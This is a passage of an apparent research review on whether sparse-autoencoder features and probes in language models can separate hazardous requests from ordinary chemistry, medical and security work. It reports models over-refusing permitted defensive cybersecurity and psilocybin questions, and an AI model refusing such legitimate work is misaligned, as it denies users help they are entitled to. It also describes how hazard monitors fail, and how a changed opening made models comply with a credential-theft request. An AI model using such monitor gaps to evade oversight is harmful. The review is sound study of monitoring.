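The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds the five category scores, and $\mathbf{s}$ holds the judges' weights for the five kinds of answer. The matrix $T$ maps each kind of answer to the feature pattern DeLeeuw expects with it, and the cosine compares this expected pattern with the actual one. $D$ is 0 when the two point in the same direction, and higher values mean a greater mismatch, for example when a model refuses while its hazard features stay active.

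$T$ has to be estimated from examples, a step called calibration. In the main experiment, DeLeeuw estimated it from the same 75 prompts on which he then reported results. Average $D$ was 0.467 for benign prompts and 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones, a large difference (Cohen's $d$ = 1.29). But the dual-use and hazard-adjacent tiers were nearly indistinguishable, with 95% intervals of 0.612 to 0.697 and 0.619 to 0.715.

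The large difference between the tiers reversed in a fairer test. When DeLeeuw calibrated $T$ on a separate set of prompts with different framing, benign prompts scored almost a full standard deviation higher than hazard-adjacent ones (Cohen's $d$ = −0.967). A score whose direction depends on the calibration prompts cannot rank texts by hazard, and DeLeeuw presents the original values only as a proof of concept.

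The results look much cleaner on Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a newer small model, where $D$ averaged 0.896 for the 59 prompts that the model answered and 0.249 for the 16 that it refused, with no overlap. DeLeeuw considers this gap real structure in the model's activations, but warns that nobody has validated it as a hazard signal. The gap may instead reflect little more than the judges' labels, because their verdict $\mathbf{s}$ is an input to $D$. Even if the features were identical on every prompt, $D$ would take one value for compliance and another for refusal. Nearly constant features would also produce the tiny spread seen within each group, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004.

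### Chemistry, pharmacology and toxicology

No published experiment appears to have run chemistry coursework, pharmacology lectures or toxicology texts through a general-purpose language model and recorded which hazard features they activate. The closest studies label features without testing those labels, test behaviour without examining features, or examine features in models that process molecules instead of prose.

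One reason for the gap is that researchers outside the large AI companies often work with small models, and it is hard to study how a model represents knowledge it mostly lacks. Farrell and colleagues used only the biology part of WMDP because their models did worse on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

The labels come mainly from an appendix by Templeton and colleagues, which lists features of Claude 3 Sonnet for chemical weapons and nerve agents, for precursors used to make illegal drugs and explosives, and for instructions for making drugs. Another feature's label covers any mention of chemicals, hazardous materials or toxic substances. If this label is accurate, the feature should fire on a safety data sheet, a toxicology exam and the text on a bottle of bleach. However, most of the labels are short descriptions written by Claude, and the appendix includes no measurements of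 the features on teaching material.

In the same work, Templeton and colleagues did find features for ordinary chemistry. Almost all of the chemical elements that appear often in their training text had a specific feature, but the rare ones did not. Larger SAEs covered more of the rare concepts. A dangerous compound that seldom appears in the text might therefore have no feature of its own, in which case the model could represent it through several broader features that also respond to ordinary chemistry. This is an inference from the results for elements, since nobody has published an equivalent count for toxic compounds.

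The biology results cannot fill this gap because they do not transfer to chemistry. For example, one of the benign features in *CRISP* concerns chemical processes and catalysts for making materials. It counts as benign only in comparison with virology, and might well fall into the target group if the hazardous texts were about synthesizing toxic agents.

For pharmacology, the nearest evidence is DeLeeuw's comparison of hazardous biology with psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms. Psilocybin helps separate illegality from physical danger because US federal law puts it in the most restrictive class of drugs, but DeLeeuw describes it as biologically non-toxic, and the US drug regulator has given it a special designation as a promising treatment for depression. Gemma 2 refused 25% of prompts about growing the mushrooms when its answers were limited to 80 tokens and 50% when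 the limit was 150, but it refused none of the hazard-adjacent biology prompts. Llama 3.2 1B refused none of the psilocybin prompts and 91% of the hazard-adjacent ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 75% of the psilocybin pharmacology prompts, 50% of the cultivation prompts and 95% of the hazard-adjacent ones.

DeLeeuw suggests that refusals in some models follow legal status and cultural taboo more closely than danger. But each psilocybin percentage comes from three or four prompts, so 25% means one refusal. A repeat with 27 prompts on cannabis and psilocybin gave results in the same direction. Also, Gemma 2's 0% refusal rate on hazardous biology apparently comes from the oddly worded first set of prompts, on which the model hedged instead of refusing. With explicit wording, it refused 67% of hazard-adjacent prompts, a higher rate than for psilocybin. Refusal rates also don't show which features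 were active.

Researchers have also applied SAEs to chemical language models, which process molecules written as strings of characters. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) matches features to atoms and groups of atoms within a molecule. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that most features seem to represent small structural patterns, but that at least one responded to two structurally different families of molecules with related pharmacological behaviour. This matters for toxicology because it suggests that a feature can partly track what a molecule does in the body as well as its shape. But a medicine and a poison can act on the body in the same way, so such a feature may not separate them. These models also take only molecules as input, so they can't be used to study whether features distinguish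 a lecture from a request.

### Medicine and clinical questions

The evidence for medicine is also indirect. No published study seems to report how often a language model's chemical or biological hazard features fire on ordinary clinical questions. The only evidence is feature labels from studies that investigated something else.

The labels in *CRISP* divide medicine roughly by specialty. Infectious disease and immunology are in the target group, bone surgery is in the benign group, and cancer treatment is in the shared group. At another layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one target label covers shingles and vaccines for older adults. A nurse's harmless question about when a patient should have a shingles vaccine would therefore probably activate part of the biological-hazard family, while a surgeon's equally harmless question about a stiff knee probably would not. If this pattern holds in practice,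 false alarms would mostly affect infectious-disease doctors, vaccine clinics and their patients, and the average false-alarm rate over all medical questions would hide the problem.

Templeton and colleagues looked at which features in Claude 3 Sonnet have directions in activation space similar to that of an immunology feature. These include features for weakened immune systems, colds and flu, antibodies and vaccines. A cluster for legal and social immunity is farther away. The features seem to be arranged by subject, as one would expect if a feature's direction reflects its meaning. These similarities do not show whether a patient's question about flu would also activate the features for engineered viruses, because features can activate together without having similar directions.

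*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a small model that processes sequences of events from health records. In the model's first layer, 45.7% of the features responded to a single type of record entry. By layer 6 only 0.5% did, and a typical feature responded to about 30 types across several clinical categories. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting values, only 21% of the features reappeared, and they advise treating individual features as illustrative. Nobody has reported the same check for the hazard features described here. If those were equally unstable, one SAE might flag the nurse's question while another trained on the same model did not.

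## What cybersecurity features respond to

Security is probably the hardest domain for a hazard monitor, because legitimate work in it often consists of carrying out an attack, whereas a vaccine developer never has to start an outbreak to test her work. Companies hire penetration testers to probe a network or application as a real attacker would, but with permission and within agreed limits. This work is routine enough to have published standards, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several, including one from NIST, the US standards agency.

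### Permission is often missing from the text

An introductory networking course may ask students to scan their own home network. A student runs a free program that tries to contact every address on the network and lists the devices that reply and the services they offer. She might find that an old printer accepts connections it doesn't need, and switch that service off. Other people run the same scan for other reasons:

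| Who runs the scan | What makes it legitimate | Where to find the permission |
|---|---|---|
| A student at home | She owns the network | Usually nowhere in writing |
| A company's administrator | It is part of the job | An employment contract or company policy |
| A hired tester | The client agreed to it | A contract that lists the systems to test |
| An intruder | Nothing | There is none |

All four could ask a chatbot how to list the devices on a network. A feature's activation depends only on the text the model has processed, so identical text produces identical activations and the same domain aggregate $S_H$, whatever its weights. A larger SAE or better labels would not help to tell the four people apart. If 100 people send the question and three are intruders, a monitor that uses only this text can either flag all 100, with 97 false alarms, or miss all three intruders.

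Intruders can claim to have permission just as authorized users can. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on web-security tasks and found that refusals depended more on surface features of the request than on the system under attack. They conclude that AI agents cannot reliably verify authorization.

The problem also affects conventional security monitoring, which records what people do rather than what they ask. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), false alarms in real systems are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. The paper's simulated data include engineers responding to an incident, administrators logging in to live servers, and nightly backups that read large amounts of data. A monitor for a language model also has to handle everyday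 coding requests, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes are somewhat similar to harmful cyber prompts.

### Insecure-code features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The most detailed descriptions of individual security features come from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found features for unsafe code, code errors and backdoors. Two of these are broad enough to fire on images, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. The unsafe code feature fired on images of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature fired on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The backdoor feature's images have concealment in common more than computer crime, so the feature might well also fire on a shop's page for a hidden baby monitor.

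To test whether the features influence what the model writes, the team also clamped them, holding a feature at a chosen value while the model generated text. When asked to continue a short program that copies a greeting, Claude normally wrote it correctly. With the unsafe code feature clamped at five times its highest observed activation, Claude reserved one byte too little memory for the copy, which causes a buffer overflow, and did not release the memory afterwards. Clamping the backdoor feature made the model write a backdoor.

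Forgetting that one byte is a classic beginner's mistake. The unsafe code feature therefore seems to represent weak code rather than an attack. A cyber-hazard family that included it might give a high score to a student's homework, or to the teacher's comments on it, while an intruder's question about scanning a network contains no weak code and might barely activate it. The clamping experiment shows that the feature can influence the model's output, but it set the feature to five times its normal maximum, so it provides little evidence about the feature's role in ordinary use.

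The feature responds to abstract discussion, which is likely to cause false alarms on lectures but may also be useful. Templeton and colleagues hope that an SAE trained on discussions of a danger will also detect real instances of it.

Finding bugs is a better-defined goal than judging whether someone may exploit them. Whether a function has a bug depends mostly on its code, which the model can read, while permission to exploit the bug depends on who owns the machine. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) explores bug detection by feeding SAE features to simple classifiers.

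### Warning about vulnerable code and writing it

Security teachers often show students vulnerable code and tell them not to write anything like it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether such a warning changes which features are active. The experiment used Gemma-2-2B with a public SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 20. It compared activations while the model generated vulnerable code without a warning, vulnerable code with a warning such as "DO NOT USE", and secure code.

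Enkhbayar found 47 highly active candidate features and tested them with the knockoff filter from his earlier study, accepting 10% false discoveries on average. Eleven passed. The most prominent, feature 8684, has a Neuronpedia label about code execution. Its activation reached 150 to 180 on vulnerable code, with or without the warning, but stayed below 20 on secure code. Enkhbayar reports a similar pattern for the related features and concludes that the model represents warning about a vulnerability and implementing it as the same operation.

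The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the warned examples contain the vulnerable code. A feature for some property of that code should fire with or without the warning, even if the model represents the warning correctly with other features. A better test would compare vulnerable code with a prose explanation of the same flaw. Enkhbayar created such explanations for a separate training experiment but did not include them in the feature comparison.

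If the narrower finding holds, a score built from features like 8684 would rise on a security textbook that prints a bad example, no matter how clearly the author condemns it. A monitor using that score would need other features to detect the warning.

The result of eleven features is also fragile. At the 10% limit, the filter cannot select between one and nine features, so eleven is close to the smallest nonzero number it can return. On average, about one of the eleven would be a false discovery.

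Enkhbayar also trained a linear probe on the vulnerable code without warnings, and it assigned 100% confidence to the warned code. This may be weaker evidence of overlap than it looks, because elsewhere he describes cases in which the probe gave 0.99 to safe code and only about 0.10 to vulnerable code that followed a conversational opening. He attributes these scores to the opening words shifting the activations. Alternatively, the probe may have partly learned to detect whether an answer starts immediately with code, in which case its confidence on the warned examples is weak evidence that it detected vulnerabilities.

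The study's behavioural results come from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B. Enkhbayar fine-tuned it on different kinds of examples and measured how often it then wrote vulnerable code:

| Training examples | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose explanations without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect mentions, such as news about hacking | 23.3% |
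| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar calls the rates with and without warnings statistically indistinguishable, but the samples were probably small. All six rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs each. At that size, the 95% interval for the effect of the warning runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The training clearly made the model write more vulnerable code even with warnings, but the warnings may have helped somewhat.

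The feature overlap in Gemma may not explain this behaviour in Llama, since nobody has checked whether Llama has similar features. Enkhbayar, the study's only author, acknowledges that it covers only code and models of up to three billion parameters, and that the features he identified may be stand-ins for something else. Until another group repeats it with matched teaching text, the study is a reason to test for this kind of false alarm, but it does not show how common such alarms are.

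### Refusals at a defensive competition

The largest set of real defensive requests gives evidence about models' outputs, not their features. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The paper counts every refusal as a mistake because the organizers permit all of this work.

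They tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%, or 291 refusals, but it varied a lot with the wording:

| Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| With an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorization, such as "blue team" (a term for defenders) | 21.8% |
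| The same tasks after a rewrite that removes the sign | 13.7% |
| Without a sign of authorization | 11.6% |
| With both an attack-related word and a sign of authorization | 50.0% |

The headline figure of 2.72 is the ratio of the first two rates. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but the students wrote them for different tasks, and a prompt containing "exploit" may ask for something riskier. The published rewriting instructions remove signs of authorization and keep the attack-related words. The correlation therefore does not establish that the words themselves caused the refusals.

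Campbell and colleagues' method of counting refusals may also inflate the ratio. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. The list includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% for the automatic method. They treat their rates as upper bounds and expect the patterns to hold. But false matches are more likely in answers about attacks, so they could exaggerate the difference between the groups as well as the overall rate. They might also explain part of the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis.

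The result on stated authorization has a better control because the rewritten prompts ask for the same tasks. Removing the signs of authorization lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers often make them falsely. However, they describe rewriting prompts that a model had already refused. Models' responses vary between attempts, so repeating the original prompts would probably also eliminate some of these refusals. The published comparison does not include such a repeat.

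The relevant groups are also much smaller than the full set of 2,390 prompts. The percentages imply that around 120 prompts had an attack-related word and around 135 had a sign of authorization. Only about ten had both, so the 50% refusal rate means roughly five refusals. The list of signs is also broad. It includes "our network" and "competition", which can appear in prompts that don't claim permission for anything.

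Nearly nine in ten refusals were on prompts with none of the attack-related words. A classifier that used only those words and signs of authorization predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.572, barely above chance, while one that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning) reached 0.827. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse text that is close in meaning to harmful content, and that defenders' questions are often close to it.

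The same mistake might occur with a family of hazard-domain features, but the study does not show that it would. A model can refuse a request when no hazard feature is active, or answer one when several are. The data also contain no requests from real attackers, so they cannot show whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders.

### Judging the content instead of the person

Authorization matters less if the technical content of a request already shows that it is too dangerous to answer, or harmless enough to answer anyway. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for judging requests by this content in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated them on technical substance, ignoring any stated purpose. They looked for pairs of prompts that had the same ratings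 but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the framework until they found no obvious ones. The final framework has five dimensions. Nobody seems to have tested SAE features against them, so the last column of this table is an inference from the dimensions' definitions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Could features register it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Partly. An explanation and a finished program look different, but the remaining work depends on the rest of the attack |
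| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the purpose is an attack | Partly. The text may name a hospital, but it may also leave out the target |
| Technical complexity | The level of security expertise in the answer | Probably, although expert defenders would score highly too |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's or organization's security | Weakly. The text may describe a defensive task, but the benefit depends on the system |
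| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often such requests come from legitimate users | Not from one text. A developer would have to count similar requests in real traffic |

The first dimension is the closest to hazardous know-how. Linder and colleagues illustrate it with a series of requests about the same codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing a working exploit for them contributes meaningfully, and also finding targets and running the exploit against them comes close to fully automating the attack. A feature for software vulnerabilities would probably be active on the last three requests, so a useful family would also need features that distinguish finding a flaw from using it.

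In another example, two nearly identical prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a particular type of network device. Three established frameworks for classifying attacks put both prompts in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low risk and quite common, since many ordinary programs start this way, and the network device request as medium risk and quite uncommon. A feature for the technique would be equally active on both. A feature for the device's brand might separate them, but interpreting the difference would require knowledge of how administrators use these devices.

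The argument for judging content is most convincing at the extremes. In one test, the request was to copy files that seemed to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the access logs. Three leading models refused when the request opened with an openly malicious statement, but complied when the same instructions followed a different opening. The experts rated the actions as a meaningful contribution to an attack with limited defensive benefit, and few legitimate users would need them. A monitor could reasonably flag this request without knowing who sent it. At the other extreme, a basic explanation of the home network scan contributes little to an attack and helps many legitimate users, so a developer could allow it for everyone, including the occasional intruder.

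This leaves many requests in between. Linder and colleagues present three example policies that often lead to different decisions for the same ratings. For instance, if a request has a meaningful contribution, medium risk and moderate defensive benefit, and is quite uncommon among legitimate users, one policy allows it and the other two refuse it. Jones and colleagues likewise place most current cybersecurity work in a category where the right answer depends on context. For these requests, a developer must either accept that some will be wrongly allowed and others wrongly refused, or get information from outside the text, for example by verifying users.

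The ratings are uncertain. Linder and colleagues call the framework a structured synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement. They describe the frequency labels as highly subjective because experts rely on what they have seen at their own workplaces. They recommend using data instead. They also rate each request in isolation, so they may miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. A domain aggregate that scores one text at a time would have the same weakness.

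## Why hazardous and ordinary text share features

Part of the overlap between hazardous and ordinary text comes from how researchers train and label SAEs, and better methods might reduce it. The rest comes from the texts themselves and would remain even if every feature were perfect. A developer who wants fewer false alarms needs to know which part is causing them, because a better SAE would help only with the first.

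### Rare hazards and common language

An SAE's loss is an average over its training text, so a feature has to be useful often to be worth learning. Suppose a feature for laboratory methods would lower the loss by 1 on 1,000 of every million tokens, while a feature for one step in making a weapon would lower it by 10 on a single token in every million. The laboratory feature would lower the average loss 100 times as much. Hazardous text also consists mostly of ordinary technical language, which common features already reconstruct fairly well, so a specialized feature would add little.

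Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be to get its own feature, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In an SAE with $N$ features that are ever active, a concept that appeared about once in every $N$ tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own feature. Their largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. By the same relationship, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion such features to have the same chance.

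A model can know about something even when the SAE has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The model can still represent a concept through a combination of broader features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state could together identify New York City. The model may represent rare toxic compounds in the same way.

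This explanation is plausible for hazards, but the measurements cover single words, and hazardous know-how is usually a combination of steps. An SAE of ordinary size with specific features for rare hazardous procedures would be evidence against it. It is also unclear whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's matters more. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two because the texts were so similar. Training an SAE on more virology should produce narrower virology features if the SAE's text matters, but it might have little effect if the model's text matters more.

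### Splitting, absorption and gaps in coverage

A larger SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Among the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) reports similar splitting in SAEs trained on embeddings of whole documents. Splitting could help a hazard monitor. If a broad pathogen feature divided into features for vaccines, hospital outbreaks and weapons programmes, the monitor could use only the weapons feature.

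The narrower features can also leave gaps. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a problem called absorption, in which a general "math" feature stays inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. The penalty on active features explains why. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction of length 1 for mathematics in general and $\mathbf{v}$ a perpendicular direction of length 1 for whatever is specific to algebra, so that a token about algebra has the activation $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. Two separate features can reconstruct it, or a single feature that points along the sum:

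$$\text{two features: } \lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{one feature: } \lambda\,\|\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

Both options reconstruct the token perfectly, but the single feature has the lower penalty. Training therefore favours an algebra feature that includes the general math direction, and the "math" feature turns off on algebra tokens, where its label suggests it should fire. If the same thing happened to a general pathogen feature, it might stay inactive on a text about one well-known pathogen, and a monitor that relied on it would miss the text.

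Tian and colleagues measure such gaps by a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of new texts that activate the feature when they are similar to texts that already do. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating snippets, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with about a million. Larger SAEs also had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE types they compared in a separate collection.

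The drop is modest, but the test may understate the problem for hazards. It excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and features for rare hazards would often fall below that limit. For the million-feature SAEs, the exclusion rules removed 79% of the features in the sample.

### Labels and weak activations

A feature's label fits its strongest activations best, but a monitor also receives the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to score about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations scored consistently high, and scores fell as activation weakened. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

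Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why a feature becomes less specific when it activates weakly. Weak activation may reflect lower confidence that the concept is present, or text about a related idea. The loss of specificity may also come from interference between features that are not quite perpendicular, or from a slightly wrong label. The four features were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so features that are harder to interpret might well lose specificity faster.

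If a domain score is a plain sum of feature activations, 40 features at 0.5 contribute as much as one feature at 20, so a lecture that touches on many topics might score as high as a text with one strong match. One remedy is to treat activations below a threshold as zero, which Templeton and colleagues found can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction.

This remedy would not prevent every false alarm. Even the strongest examples for Claude's bioweapons feature read like a biodefence lecture.

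A feature can have a convincing label and still miss many relevant texts. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features in a million-feature SAE that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated texts similar to real examples, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated texts probably do not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. About 6% of the well-labelled features had serious gaps, a small share that could still matter in a family of 20 features.

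### Shared knowledge and missing purpose

Some features fire on both hazardous and ordinary text because both use the same knowledge. Farrell and colleagues' natural selection feature is an example. Splitting it into narrower features for mutation, fitness and selective pressure would not separate the two kinds of text, because a public health student needs those concepts too.

Shared knowledge does not make every feature overlap, however. A language model's activations depend on the preceding text as well as the current word, so the same sentence about mutation can produce different activations in an exam question and in a request for a procedure. Other features may represent what the user wants done with the knowledge. If a feature fires on hazardous texts but not on harmless ones that use the same facts, the shared-knowledge explanation is wrong for that feature.

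Purpose is harder still, because the text may not contain it, as with a request to scan a network whose owner is unknown. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, describes the problem with a simple relation:

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

Whether a request counts as harmful ($H$) depends on its text ($T$), the user's intent ($I$) and the context ($C$), which includes authorization, role and target. A monitor inside the model has access only to $T$.

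### Harmfulness as a separate representation

A model might still represent harmfulness separately from the topic, in which case a monitor could use that representation and ignore the shared features. Evidence for this comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B). The paper compared each model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the input, after the markers that the chat format adds.

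At each position, they calculated the average activations for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmless requests it refused and harmful ones it answered. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes were mostly closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the input they were closer to the average for requests that got the same response. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness first and the decision to refuse slightly later.

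In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether these representations affect the model's judgment. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request, the model began to answer "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". If both directions only made the model refuse more, both should have favoured "No".

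Harmfulness also predicted some of the models' mistakes. A classifier based on it correctly labelled 100% of the harmless prompts that Llama 2 had refused, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. It was less accurate on harmful requests that the models had answered, correctly labelling 93.9% for Llama 2, 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also found that refusal and judgment can use different information. In a causal experiment, Reblitz-Richardson transferred parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Transferring more of the model's moral representation kept increasing the effect on its moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once it matched the effect of transferring a single harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal depended on broad moral content,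 so the result does not hold for every model.

Hazard monitoring requires separating harmfulness from topic as well as from refusal. Zhao and colleagues drew their harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and many of their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in topic as well as harm. The harmfulness direction also changed with the type of risk. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal, where 1 means two directions are identical. The harmfulness direction therefore seems at least partly tied to topic. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier can fail on examples from outside its domain.

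SAE features may be more superficial than these directions. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Yeo and others that used an SAE to separate harmfulness features from refusal features, but the harmfulness features often corresponded to dangerous trigger words in the prompt.

### Probes that learn wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for malicious requests mostly learn surface patterns. As in earlier work, probes on seven open models classified at least 98% of familiar kinds of prompts correctly. But they recognized between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests they had not trained on. On the familiar prompts, a simple classifier that counted words and phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

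The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". Across three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites correctly. When the researchers paraphrased some of the harmless rewrites to remove the characteristic phrasing, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test suite that uses alarming words in harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

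This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, though their training required little else. The harmful examples had a characteristic form that the everyday instructions lacked, so a probe could succeed by learning that form. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes because the models themselves classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used ordinary instructions and openly harmful requests, which a classifier that only counts words can also separate, so it does not show that the models can recognize harm in difficult cases.

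Reading activations before the model answers does not solve this problem. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes this approach and presents it as a way to capture latent intent rather than artifacts of the generated text. It excludes the effects of the answer's wording, but not those of the prompt's wording. Probes for deception have a similar weakness. According to *Position* (2026), they often fire on harmless sarcasm or on an actor rehearsing a deceptive line.

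Better training data seems to help. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompt types held out from training. Their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other sources, and they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes seem to detect more than wording, but wording still affects them.

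### Different requests on the same topic

Schwarz's experiment comes closest to separating harm from topic. Schwarz used language models to generate pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one for a harmful action and one for legitimate work, and reviewed them by hand. Schwarz then used these pairs to test probes that had been trained on openly harmful requests and everyday instructions. The tests covered five open models, two of which were community versions with modified refusal behaviour.

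| Test | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on openly harmful requests and XSTest's harmless prompts | 0.996 to 0.999 |
| AUROC on the 70 main matched pairs | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 82.9% to 92.9% |
| Harmful requests flagged at the original threshold | 94.3% to 100% |
| Matched harmless requests flagged at that threshold | 68.6% to 98.6% |

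The probes usually ranked the harmful request above its partner, but a monitor needs a single threshold across all topics. For example, a request to deploy malware might score 8 and a request to analyze it 6, while a harmful chemistry request scores 5 and its harmless partner 3. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the request to analyze malware. Even with new thresholds chosen from the matched pairs, the average error rate was 22.9% to 32.9%, with missed harmful requests and false alarms weighted equally.

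Unlike Wang and colleagues' probes, these rarely flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest. A monitor can therefore handle harmless prompts with alarming words well and still fail on legitimate work in a dangerous field.

Training the probes on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations must therefore have contained information about the requested action that the probes had not learned to use in their original training. The pairs were synthetic and differed in what the text requested, so the result does not extend to users who send the same words for different reasons. Schwarz also did not test SAE features, which may lose some of the information in the full activations.

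### Which causes better tools could remove

| Cause | What could reduce it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rare hazards lack their own features | A larger SAE, perhaps trained on more text from the domain | Concepts too rare to learn |
| Splitting and absorption leave gaps | Families that include the narrower features, with tests of sensitivity | Gaps in features too rare to test |
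| Labels ignore weak activations | Labels from all activation levels, and a minimum activation | Features whose strongest texts are ordinary |
| Training texts differ in topic or wording | Matched benign text | Differences that the matching missed |
| Hazardous and ordinary work use the same knowledge | Features or probes for the requested action | Explanations that are equally useful to both |
| The text does not reveal purpose or authorization | Information from outside the text | Identical requests, if the monitor has only the text |

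The first four causes are problems of method, but the last is not. Shared knowledge is partly a problem of method, since a monitor may be able to distinguish the requests even when the facts are the same. Matched text is probably the best place to start, because a developer can use it without retraining the SAE and it would expose several of the other problems.

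## Whether combining features separates hazard from expertise

Single hazard features often fire on ordinary expertise, so a monitor would normally combine a family of them. Their mistakes may then cancel out, to an extent that depends on the rule for combining the features and on whether they make different mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a test of a family of hazard-domain features against matched benign text, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, an early bioweapons classifier at Anthropic, and comparisons of SAE features with ordinary probes on related tasks.

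### One feature or several

The simplest rule raises an alarm if any feature in the family fires. Suppose that a family has 40 features, that each fires on 0.5% of benign texts, and that they fire independently of one another. The false positive rate is then

$$1 - (1-0.005)^{40} \approx 0.18$$

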